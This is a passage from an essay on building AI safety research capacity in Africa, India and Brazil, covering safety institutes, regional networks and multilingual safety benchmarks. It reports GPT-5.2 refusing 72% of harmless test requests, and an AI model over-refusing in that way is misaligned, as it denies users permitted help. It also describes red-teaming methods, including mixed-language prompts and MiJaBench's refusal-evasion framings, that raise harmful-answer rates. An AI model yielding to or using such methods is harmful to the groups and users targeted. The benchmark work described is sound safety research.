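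A country's membership in the network reflects its diplomacy more than its ability to test models. Kenya, the only African member, joined without an institute. Its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it at the launch in 2024, and no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute when *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* appeared the following year. India has announced an institute but is not a member, even though the UK's AISI expected the network to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026.

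Kenya's gains from its seat are hard to measure. It hears what other members are learning, and it can ask them to take African concerns seriously. Around the time of the Seoul meeting, fellow members Singapore, Canada and France published three papers on open questions in testing. Kenya's absence from that list proves little, since Japan and South Korea, which have institutes, were absent too. But a special envoy's office will struggle to write such papers without technical staff.

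The Brazilian case is weaker still. Kore and Dhawan report that Brazil announced an institute focused on environmental applications at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Brazil is not a member of the network. An announcement at a summit commits a government to very little, as India's experience shows, and an institute with that focus might do hardly any safety research, even in the broad sense. Brazil does take part in non-governmental cooperation through ITS Rio, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro.

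### One institute for a region or one for each country

A rough calculation shows why people want to pool experts. Britain's institute had more than 30 technical researchers after about a year. Thirty for each of the African Union's 55 members would be 1,650 people, more than half of Dewi Erwan's estimate for the whole field. Even five each would be 275. Adan and colleagues warn that building an institute in every country might duplicate work wastefully, and point to regional institutes as an alternative.

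A regional institute has less power to get things done than a national one. If a national institute finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, it can go to a health minister who can stop clinics from buying it. A regional institute would have to persuade each government separately, and some would ignore the finding.

Trust is a problem for both national and regional institutes. When many governments share an institute, more officials may see its results. Adan and colleagues note that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will share the results widely. But citizens may have good reason to distrust a national institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* describes activists' fears about police use of facial recognition in Uganda. A Ugandan institute would have to investigate the government that employed its staff. A regional one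 would be a little more independent of that government, though it would still need its permission to examine the system.

Experience so far doesn't show that regional institutions are faster to set up than national ones, although the argument made by Wiaterek and colleagues implies they should be. The Africa AI Council seems not to have acted on their proposal in 19 months. India, a single country with plenty of researchers and money, had not formally set up its institute after 20 months. The hub in Cape Town was quicker than either, probably because a university and a non-profit needed only each other's agreement and a grant. They did without a government mandate, which is the slow part to obtain.

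Dividing the work between national and regional institutions seems better than choosing one or the other. Compute, tests of frontier models and negotiations with companies are expensive and differ little from country to country, so a region could share them. A ministry could employ two or three people who understand the results and know which systems the government is about to buy. Wiaterek and colleagues propose something similar, except that their task force would shrink to a forum as national units matured. Keeping the costly testing at the regional level permanently would probably be better, since most countries will never be able to afford it alone.

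Countries can also pool their efforts by subject rather than by region. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in February 2026, brings together 15 organisations, mostly from Africa, India and Latin America. They include ITS Rio, an AI centre at IIT Madras and Masakhane, which works on African languages. The Global Center on AI Governance, a founding member, says the network will collect evidence of harm from AI and carry out community-led assessments. The network could start without governments signing an agreement, so no government is obliged to consider its findings.

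### Whether a small institute can do anything useful

Kore and Dhawan report the concern that, without enough money and technical skill, institutes in the Global South will become token members of international bodies. This could happen to an institute in Nairobi. Without early access, it would first see a new model on the day of its public release. With little compute, it couldn't run large automated tests, and its best engineers would leave for companies that paid several times as much. Such an institute could do harm if ministers cited it as proof that the AI systems they bought were being checked.

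The most common answer is for institutes to share their test results, as Adan and colleagues recommend. A country could then learn about a model that only the British or American institute was able to examine. They also propose levels of membership, in which countries new to the subject would join working groups and see some of the shared material but have no vote, and a joint fund for members that cannot pay their own way. These ideas would help, but the richer institutes would still decide what to share, and they are likely to hold back results about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

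Others want richer countries to help build the institutes. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, which Podar, Baffour and colleagues wrote for youth groups before the Paris summit of February 2025, asks governments in the Global North to support safety institutes in the Global South through partnerships and fellowships. It also calls for joint responses to emergencies and joint safety tests across continents. It recommends studying the obstacles within six months and implementing the proposals within two years, by early 2027.

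Joint tests have an advantage over shared results because participants learn how to run the tests. An engineer in Nairobi who runs the Swahili part of an exercise, using software that another institute wrote, can run her own version next time. The network's new guidance should make this easier. It covers how to decide what a test is for, choose benchmarks, record a model's settings so that two institutes can compare their results, and get the model's best performance. This last step matters because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

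An institute can also choose work that fits its resources. France's institute, in advice that UK AISI summarises, recommends that testers with few resources start with the decision their work will inform and ask what result would change it. They should then run a quick, cheap test and go further only if it finds something. Suppose Kenya's health ministry is considering a chatbot for clinics. Two people with ordinary paid access could ask it several hundred medical questions in Swahili and English, and have a few doctors grade the answers. If the Swahili answers were much worse, the ministry would have learned something important for very little money. The ministry could also make access for testers a condition of the contract, which would let the institute examine the chatbot more closely than the public can.

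None of this would let Kenya test how well an unreleased frontier model can design viruses. Kenya would have to rely on the companies and the few institutes with early access, and a new institute in Nairobi would change little. The argument that governments cannot judge systems they cannot test is therefore much stronger for the systems a country buys and uses than for the most dangerous frontier capabilities. Even for those capabilities, a government needs someone who can read a British test report and tell the minister how far to believe it.

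Specialising could also improve a small institute's bargaining position with larger ones. If Kenya could produce reliable results on how well safeguards work in Swahili, it could offer them in exchange for results it cannot produce itself.

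## The case for research that local researchers are best placed to do

Some researchers would base a whole strategy on local advantages, such as the one Nairobi has in testing Swahili. They want new research communities to start with problems that their languages and surroundings help them see, then use the results to change what the rest of the field studies.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, her own country (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). A pregnant woman whose waters have broken should go to a clinic, but the local phrase she would use to tell a health chatbot literally means that she has thrown away water. A system that works from the English translation could miss an emergency that anyone who grew up with the language would recognize at once.

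The strategy also suits places with few mentors and little compute, because a small group can run tests like these even if it can't compete with an AI company on new training methods.

Some researchers go further and argue that the field should change its agenda. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on where and how people use it. Deployment risks include credit-scoring software that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare systems that give people no way to appeal. A model could pass every test at a foreign institute and still do a lot of harm in a country whose courts and regulators are weak. Okolo started a series at the Brookings Institution in which authors from the Global Majority question Western definitions of safety for similar reasons.

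Many of Orembo's examples need lawyers and regulators at least as much as AI researchers. Safety across languages counts as safety on any definition, and it is a better test of the strategy because researchers can measure it.

### Why safety training in English may not carry over

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text. Most of it is in English and other widely written languages, but there is enough Yoruba or Swahili for the model to pick up some of each. Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples, again mostly in English.

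A model that had learned to recognise harm itself would refuse harmful requests in every language it understood. But a model may have learned in part to react to particular English words and phrases, so it could understand a harmful request in Yoruba well enough to answer it without having learned to refuse it.

Mixing languages can cause the same problem. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* describes tests in which models answered about 9% of harmful requests in English and about 69% when the wording mixed languages. In some Arabic and Hindi cases the rate exceeded 90%. The researchers examined the models' internals and found that the mixture shifted attention from words such as "violence" to harmless parts of the sentence. Factual corrections that developers make in English also often fail to change a model's answers in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada.

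A model can also fail to understand a request, in which case it neither refuses nor helps. A tester who counts only harmful answers will then record the model as safe.

### How researchers build a multilingual benchmark

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Swahili and Yoruba. The team started with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from an existing English benchmark, and native speakers adapted the harmful ones to African settings. For example, a request about cheating in online exams became one about Uganda's national exams. People in Nigeria wrote another 343 harmful requests on subjects such as local government and regional conflict. The team dropped any that GPT-5.2 refused too easily.

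Software translated each request, and native speakers corrected the translations. The team also made versions that mix English with the African language, for a total of 986 prompts per language.

Another AI model, GPT-4.1, labelled each answer as a harmful answer, a refusal or a "deflection", meaning an answer that missed the point, usually because the model being tested had not understood. Three native speakers in each of six languages then graded a sample of 1,500 answers to check whether the AI grader was reliable.

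The table gives the AI grader's results for harmful requests, excluding the mixed-language versions. The African figures are averages over six languages, without isiXhosa. The remaining answers were deflections.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, African languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 60.7% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
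| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 83.1% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 79.9% | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 43.4% | 13.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.7% | 78.1% | 17.9% | 11.6% |
| Average of all models tested | 78.1% | 62.7% | 15.8% | 17.2% |

On average, refusals fell by about 15 percentage points outside English, but harmful answers rose by less than two. Most of the difference was deflection, which rose from 6% to 20%. So the most common failure in these languages was that the model didn't understand the request. This is less dangerous than a harmful answer, but still a serious problem for someone who needs medical advice.

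GPT-5.2's high refusal rate is also less impressive because the model refused 72% of the harmless English requests, which superficially resemble the harmful ones. A model can do well on a test of harmful requests by refusing nearly everything, but it would then be of little use.

### From GPT-4 in Zulu to current models

GPT-4's failures in Zulu date from 2023 and are a poor guide to today's best models. Akinode and colleagues did not test Zulu, but they did test isiXhosa, a closely related language. When they translated the original harmful requests directly into isiXhosa, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of them, the same as in English. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 10%, compared with 2% in English.

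Cheaper models can be much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of these requests in English, 33% in isiXhosa and 58% in Yoruba. A clinic or small company in Lagos may well choose a cheap model, so the people who depend on these languages could be using the models that handle them worst.

The mixed-language problem also looks smaller in newer models. Akinode and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to about 10% of mixed-language prompts, against 9% of the English originals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers less often in mixed language than in English. They did not test Hindi or Arabic, where the earlier rates were highest, but 69% is not typical of every model and language.

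Local knowledge made a difference even in English. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of the original English requests and 7% of the versions adapted to African settings. The adapted versions contained more detail, so the two sets are not exactly equivalent. Still, someone who only translated an American benchmark would have missed these failures.

The native speakers' grades are the best evidence that such work needs native speakers. GPT-4.1's grades matched theirs on 80% of answers in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Newer AI graders raised overall agreement from 65% to between 68% and 70%, which is still poor with only three labels. The native speakers also checked GPT-5.2's answers to 50 requests in each language, and found that it refused 80% in Swahili but only 18% in Amharic. Across the six languages, they judged 26% of its answers harmful, compared with the AI grader's 9% for the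 full set. The 50 requests may have been harder than average, but the table's figures for African languages could easily be too optimistic.

Other recent studies found similar gaps, some of them larger. In *LSR* (2026), refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, and warns that low rates of harmful answers often reflect a model's poor understanding of the language. But Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and rarely gave harmful answers in any of them, so a model does not have to become more dangerous as it learns a language.

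The choice of grader can change the size of the gap. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares two automatic graders on answers in ten African languages. The new one, built for the study, detected more refusals than the standard one, possibly because it could read long answers without cutting them off. Some apparently unsafe behaviour in African languages may therefore be measurement error, which is another reason to have native speakers check the results.

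### A benchmark from Brazil

MiJaBench comes from the Federal University of Goiás, in the interior of Brazil. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) asked whether models protect some groups from hate speech better than others. They created 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese, designed to get a model to produce hateful text about one of 16 groups, including Black people, Muslims, immigrants and disabled people.

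Each prompt started from a hateful sentence written in the prompt's own language, since insults often lose their meaning in translation. An AI model, Qwen 3, then combined the sentence with one of many fictional settings and one of four methods for getting around refusals. The prompts used the same methods for every group, so differences in the results should mostly reflect how the models treat the groups.

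The team ran the prompts on 14 models and collected 615,454 answers. Twelve of the models were open-weight, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the other two were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Three AI models graded the answers by majority vote. Their grades agreed with those of human experts on about 90% of a sample of 2,112 answers, a much higher rate than for AI graders in Amharic or Yoruba.

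A single model's success in resisting these attacks varied by up to 42% depending only on the group. Models protected Black people best and disabled people much less well. The ranking was similar in both languages, but the differences were smaller in Portuguese. The success rate for Black people was 12 percentage points above average in English and 5 points above in Portuguese, while the rate for disabled people was 8 points below average in English and 4 points below in Portuguese.

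Larger models often had larger gaps in defence rates between groups. The overall defence rate was 2% for a small Qwen model and 16% for one nearly twenty times its size. The larger model's rate was 31% for Black people but only 7% or 8% for people with mental or physical disabilities.

Brito and colleagues also tried a remedy. They trained a small Llama model on examples of good refusals but left out every example about Native Americans. Its success rate in resisting attacks on Native Americans still rose from 32% to 73%. This suggests that models can learn a more general idea of what is hateful, and that the unequal protection is not inevitable.

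The study contains no harmless prompts, so the retrained model may have learned to refuse more often whether or not a prompt is harmful. The models are also at least a generation old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

MiJaBench supports the strategy, though perhaps in an unexpected way. Portuguese is not a low-resource language, an AI model wrote the final prompts, and the biggest gaps were in English. The team's knowledge of Brazil mattered for the Portuguese half, but the main finding concerns models that people use everywhere. Researchers at a public university, with Brazilian public funding and far from any frontier AI company, found a general weakness in how developers train models to be safe. People who want to change the field's agenda hope for roughly this kind of result.

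### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI aims to organise such work across countries. Five founding organisations launched it at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026: the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. The Global Center on AI Governance lists other members, including the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, the Khazanah Research Institute in Malaysia and an AI laboratory at the IT company Cognizant.

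Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, to support a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

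This agenda is broad, and only the first project is close to the work on refusals. The guidance for buyers could have the most practical effect, because it would help governments act on test results.

The network's funding is unclear. The Global Center's account of it doesn't name a funder, and at the launch Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission promised support but gave no amount. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras said there was not enough money for safety work. He knew of similar networks in Africa and China and another at the United Nations, wanted them to coordinate, and asked how many separate networks the Gates Foundation would want to pay for. A funder could reasonably ask the same question before supporting another network.

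By June 2026 the network had sent recommendations to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and announced a Global South AI Safety Report, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). The report will cover how people in the Global South use AI, what harms result and where existing safety frameworks fall short. The network aims to publish the first edition before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. These are early steps, and the benchmarks and health evaluations will be a much better test of what the network can do.

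### Whether companies could hire the speakers

The strategy assumes that local researchers have something that existing centres can't easily get. TukaBench doesn't fit this assumption well. Its lead authors work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and others on the team work at Microsoft. They hired native speakers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid $0.50 for each translation, $0.40 for each mixed-language prompt and $0.20 for each answer graded. At those rates, and excluding the people who wrote the original requests in Nigeria, this work cost a little over $4,000, which any large AI company could afford.

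Digital Watch's *Global South at the heart of India AI plan* (2026) describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India announced at the same summit with a focus on local languages and emerging economies. Singh said companies had agreed to share data on how people use their models and to work on multilingual benchmarks.

Supporters of the strategy can reply that a company able to hire speakers may still have no reason to. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics and safety at Cognizant, told the launch audience that companies face no penalty for being unsafe and so won't give safety enough attention. A company may also be slow to publish a test that makes its own product look bad.

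Scale is another difficulty. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said that her company would like careful local evaluation in thousands of languages, repeated regularly because models change. Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, and Masakhane is building datasets for 50. Masakhane's Chenai Chair pointed out that even "Swahili" is too simple a category, since people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very differently. A company could hire speakers for a few dozen large languages, but it would probably neglect hundreds of smaller ones.

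The most important reply for research capacity is about who chooses the questions. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, argued that benchmarks are not neutral and that a handful of institutions should not decide which harms count. A translator on TukaBench corrected about 350 prompts and earned around $175. The pay was fair by the translators' own quotes, but the job did not require them to design a study or decide what to test next. After five years of this work, our student in Nairobi would know a great deal about how models fail in Swahili but might never have led a project.

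Speaking the local language is a weaker advantage than the strategy's supporters sometimes suggest, because anyone with a modest budget can hire speakers by the hour. It is much harder to hire someone who knows which failures would matter in a Malawian clinic and has the independence to publish them.

### The risk of being confined to local topics

A division of labour could also restrict what researchers work on. Suppose our student cares most about loss of control. If funders come to expect researchers in Nairobi to test models in Swahili while those in London work on loss of control, she may easily get money for Swahili testing but struggle to fund the project she wants to do. The existing centres would then still decide what the field's central problems are, which is what the strategy was supposed to change.

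The specialism may also become less valuable. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 already refuse harmful requests almost as often in African languages as in English, according to the AI grader. If new models continue to improve, a group that can only measure refusal rates in Yoruba may have little left to find in a few years.

Researchers who worry about loss of control want to know whether a model that learned to behave safely in one situation will do so in another. Comparing a model's behavior across languages is a good way to study this. A model that refuses a harmful request in English but complies in Yoruba is a simple case where safe behavior does not carry over, and a student can study it on an open-weight model with little compute. The results can be useful well beyond the original languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* describes a method that adjusted only about 3% of a model's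 parameters and improved safety in all ten languages tested, including English and Chinese.

Local researchers can also work on both kinds of problem. A group in Buenos Aires already publishes on general alignment questions that have nothing to do with Spanish. Ravindran wants the new network to choose problems that people in one country could not solve alone, which would make it harder to treat each member as an expert only on its own country.

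These replies are convincing only if researchers are free to change topics. A funder could do a lot to ensure this by letting fellows in Nairobi propose their own topics, as GovAI does for its fellows in London, and by judging a proposal from Kenya on loss of control by the same standards as one from Berkeley.

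## The case for putting other needs first

All three approaches so far assume that training AI safety researchers is a good use of money and talented people. Some critics say that people already harmed by AI or poverty should come first. Others think that only researchers close to the leading companies can change much, or that AI will soon do the research itself. The first objection, if correct, counts against every kind of safety training, while the other two count against only some kinds and make others look better.

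### People who need help now

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are prominent critics of the ideas behind much of the field. In a 2024 paper, they trace the goal of artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any intellectual task, to the twentieth-century eugenics tradition. They argue that the movement to build such a system harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to work instead on defined tasks, for which developing safety procedures is possible.

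The same worry applies to training. Suppose our student in Nairobi could study whether lending software wrongly rejects market traders, some of whom are losing loans today. If a fellowship persuades her to work on loss of control over AI instead, there may be nobody else to study the traders' problem. London has many people who could take up such a question, but a country with very few machine-learning researchers may not.

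Attention has already shifted in this direction. Britain's institute dropped bias from its remit, and the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy. Neither decision was about training, but students tend to study what institutes and funders ask about.

Money spent on training could go to other needs. The Cape Town fellowship's $20,500 per fellow would buy several thousand mosquito nets. Some funders do face this choice. Coefficient Giving also supports global health, and the two foreign bodies that fund the hub in Cape Town also pay for ordinary development work.

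Some development economists make a similar case about AI spending in general. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warns that public debt is already high in much of the developing world, and that the full cost of AI industrial policy is often poorly measured. It recommends better governance and conditions that let businesses use AI productively. On this view, a government should first make sure that its clinics have electricity and its companies can use existing AI.

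This is a good argument against building data centres or a national model with borrowed money, and so against the most expensive plans for separate research centres. It is much weaker against training people to test AI systems. A health ministry that wants clinics to adopt a chatbot needs somebody who can tell whether it works in Swahili, and that person's salary is tiny compared with the cost of a data centre.

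Gebru and Torres's criticism is also compatible with some training. Testing a clinic's chatbot, for example, is a defined task of the kind they recommend. Their criticism applies more to programmes that prepare people for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or that favour applicants with a particular view of AI risk. The critics could fairly cite MATS, whose mentors more often shortlisted applicants whose ranking of risks matched the reference order, although the figures don't show that the rankings caused the difference.

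Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues give the best reply to those who would put off work on advanced AI in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024). They accept that poverty, conflict and weak institutions take up most of Global South governments' attention and money, but argue that these same problems leave their countries more exposed to technology that other countries build. One of the writers, Cecil Abungu, coordinates ILINA, the Kenyan programme.

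Its example is Myanmar, where less than 1% of the population had internet access in 2011 and about 44% had it by 2020. People gained information and new ways to earn a living, but hate speech and disinformation also spread on online platforms and made ethnic violence worse. A country that waits until a technology is widespread before studying its dangers may have very little time to respond.

Abungu and colleagues expect highly capable AI to do harm in six ways. It could damage poorer economies, make wars deadlier, strengthen authoritarian governments, manipulate people, weaken local cultures and act against human values. For example, companies that moved telemarketing and IT work to poorer countries could automate it and bring it home. A repressive government could set AI agents to watch its opponents day and night, and would not have to worry about officers refusing orders out of conscience.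 Citizens could go to court, but the courts in many of these countries are corrupt or under political influence.

The paper supports these forecasts mostly with expert opinion and with what weaker systems had already done. They are still a good reason for governments to pay attention to frontier AI before it reaches them, but a weaker reason to train safety researchers in particular. A telemarketer who loses her job needs sensible economic policy, and safeguards inside a model won't restore her job. Safety researchers can do more about manipulation and about models that act against human values.

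Abungu and colleagues therefore show that people in the Global South have a lot at stake, but not that a fellowship does more good than the mosquito nets. To compare the two, a funder would need to know how much a fellow who would not otherwise have entered the field typically achieves, and the career surveys don't provide this. A donor who is confident about the nets and very unsure about the fellow can reasonably choose the nets. But governments and large donors can fund more than one cause, and the sums spent on safety training in Africa are too small to do much for basic services if redirected.

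### A few companies decide how frontier models are built

A few companies decide what frontier models learn, which tests they must pass and when to release them. A researcher who persuades one of these companies to fix a dangerous flaw protects everyone who uses its models, including people in Kenya. Ten researchers in Nairobi might find the same flaw and get no answer when they report it. If so, a funder who cares about severe risks should pay for one more person near the companies before paying for several far away.

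Even well-known outside testers depend on AI companies' cooperation. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days to evaluate it before its release. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text of the summary. METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), so researchers elsewhere could not check it. A new institute in Nairobi is unlikely to get better terms.

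Access to the best AI agents may add to the companies' advantage. OpenAI asked 101 people how many colleagues they would give up for three months' use of frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of the team, The Rundown AI reports, which implies that six people with the agents would be worth about as much as ten without them. The question was hypothetical and about OpenAI's own product. Anyone can buy good agents, but few researchers in Nairobi could pay to use them nearly as much as the companies do.

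Other countries still have ways to influence the companies. Anyone can test a model once it is public, and the researchers in Goiás did not need permission to show that 14 models protected disabled people less well than other groups. A company can ignore a finding like that, but doing so will be harder if a government has read it too. Governments decide which systems their hospitals, banks and police may use, and can refuse to buy a model until its developer fixes a problem. A large market such as India has much more power here than Malawi, so the proposal for African countries to negotiate together matters.

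Diplomacy could matter more if countries agree on rules for frontier AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The American and Chinese governments would have far more say over such rules than Kenya's. But a wide international agreement needs many governments, and each needs somebody who can judge whether the terms are good.

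The student also needs to know what she herself would add, but the argument for working near the companies tends to compare the average researcher in each place. If a company in San Francisco doesn't hire her, it will probably hire somebody nearly as good, while a ministry in Nairobi may have no other candidate. Outside a company, she would also be freer to publish and could criticise all the companies equally.

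Some work has to be done close to the companies. Somebody who wants to change how a company trains its next model, or to test a model before its release, should try to work at that company or at an institute with early access. A programme in Africa that trains people for such work should help them get those jobs. But this is no reason to move the person who advises Kenya's regulator, and it would be a poor reason to shut down a group that tests public models.

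### AI may do the research before new researchers are ready

A student who starts a safety course in January 2027 is entering a field where AI already does a good deal of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without human help, the research tasks staff give them. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

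If the completion rate for the longer tasks kept rising by 22 percentage points every seven months, agents would complete nearly four in five of them by the end of 2027. This is a crude extrapolation from two measurements. OpenAI's researchers also changed the mix of tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from their choosing tasks that suit the agents.

Progress is also uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of the tasks that involved writing complex code for running finished models. A senior researcher might once have given a beginner the job of watching a training run.

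Beginners could suffer most from the automation of research. Mentors take on junior people partly out of generosity and partly because they need someone to write code and run experiments. If an AI agent does this work faster and for less money, a mentor has less reason to spend an hour a week with a student in Nairobi, and the student loses the usual way of learning which experiments are worth running. One reader of Bergal's essay on training guessed that perhaps half the people who start in the next year will always be worse at AI research than the best models.

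#### Can AI choose experiments?

A common reply is that people will still choose the experiments while agents carry them out. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. One AI model acted as the researcher. It designed experiments and interpreted the results, but had to leave writing and running the code to a second model, which was the same every time. The researcher model had 40 hours on a single powerful chip to get the best score it could.

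Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits. They took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard, then compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the model's result would be 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it doubled every 14 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

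The results don't show that AI can do all of a researcher's job. The models were given the problems and did not have to decide which were worth solving. They also received quick, reliable scores, which safety researchers rarely have. For example, nobody can measure with a single number whether a model would deceive people in a situation unlike any it has been in before. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and the result for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance.

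The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or just random variation. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Novelty is a weaker argument for human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no truly new component in any of them, but they found none in the human experts' submissions either. The experts mostly combined known methods, as did the models in their more efficient attempts. In their least efficient attempts, the models mostly followed existing recipes.

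Experts often disagree about which questions are worth studying, so it is harder to test how well models choose them. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences between the two proposals in each pair. It estimates that human researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Models may well be weaker at choosing questions than at designing studies. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

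This helps experienced researchers more than beginners like our student, who doesn't yet have their judgement and would have to acquire it faster than the models do. The Rundown AI reported that one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

#### How quickly people become useful

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving doubts that new people will arrive too late. Bergal has seen many people do useful work within a year of getting involved, some while still at university. Bergal therefore thinks most training is worth funding even if very powerful AI is close, with a partial exception for programmes aimed at school pupils.

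Like the career surveys, this impression comes from a funder of the programmes and mostly covers people who succeeded. The work could also change within a year. Someone who spends 2027 learning to run standard experiments could be ready just as AI agents take over most of them.

Agents can also speed up learning. A student who has a good question but can't program well may now be able to test it herself, and she can get feedback on a draft without waiting for a mentor in another time zone. This could help most in places with few mentors, provided someone checks the students' conclusions.

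Researchers will probably also have more checking to do. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. AI can help find such mistakes, but safety researchers have a reason not to leave all the checking to it, since they want to know whether the AI is reliable.

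Models are also becoming harder to test as they improve, according to a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This is a reason to favor people who can design new tests over people who can only run old ones.

Much useful work on AI safety is not research. In Kenya, for example, somebody has to explain a test result to the health minister, draft a rule that fits the country's law, and tell the public what a new system can do. An AI agent can help prepare the minister's briefing, but the minister will want a person to question and hold responsible, and will need that person sooner if AI progresses quickly.

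#### Which training loses most value

Long technical training would lose the most value if AI progressed quickly. A PhD that starts in 2027 might finish in 2031. If there were an even chance that AI could do nearly all safety research by then, the research career that follows would be worth roughly half as much in expectation. The PhD might still be worth funding, especially if the graduate could also teach or advise a government, but a funder should compare it with quicker options.

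AI can also change faster than a government can set up a new institution. While India was still waiting for its institute, AI agents went from helping occasionally to doing a large share of the work at leading companies. A government that expects progress to continue at this speed should hire a few testers and advisers now, within an existing body. But universities and institutes with long-term posts will be worth much more if progress slows, so it would be a mistake to abandon them because of a trend that is only a year old.

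Our student would probably do better to spend a few months learning to test systems with the help of agents than several years learning to run experiments by hand. She should also start practising early how to choose questions and check results, although courses have often taught these skills only after the technical basics.

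## How the shortage is measured

A country's shortage of AI safety researchers is the difference between the number it needs and the number it has, but nobody seems to have worked out how many any country needs. Existing measures instead count papers, government policies or staff, and a country can rank near the top on one measure and be missing from another.

### Publications

The largest count, which covers research published from 2019 to 2024, comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO uses a computer program to pick out articles about AI safety from a database of more than 280 million.

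ETO defines safety research as work that tries to make sure AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with as few harmful side effects as possible. The definition is deliberately broad and covers bias, explainability (showing why a system gave a particular answer), alignment with human values and methods for controlling AI systems. It excludes most policy research and anything about indirect effects, such as whether AI might destabilise governments, so much of ILINA's governance work would not count.

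To build the program, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these using the same written definition, and the two sets of labels matched 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rules for guessing the label, mostly searches for particular words, and used those guesses to train the program.

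ETO's *Documentation* for the database reports that staff agreed with 73% of the program's "safety research" labels, and that the program found 80% of the articles it should have found. If a country had published 1,000 safety articles, the program would find about 800 of them and wrongly add about 290 others. The total of 1,090 would be nearly right, but more than a quarter of the articles in it would be about something else. The program may do worse on ordinary AI research, because the test articles included some from safety-related conferences, where safety papers are much more common.

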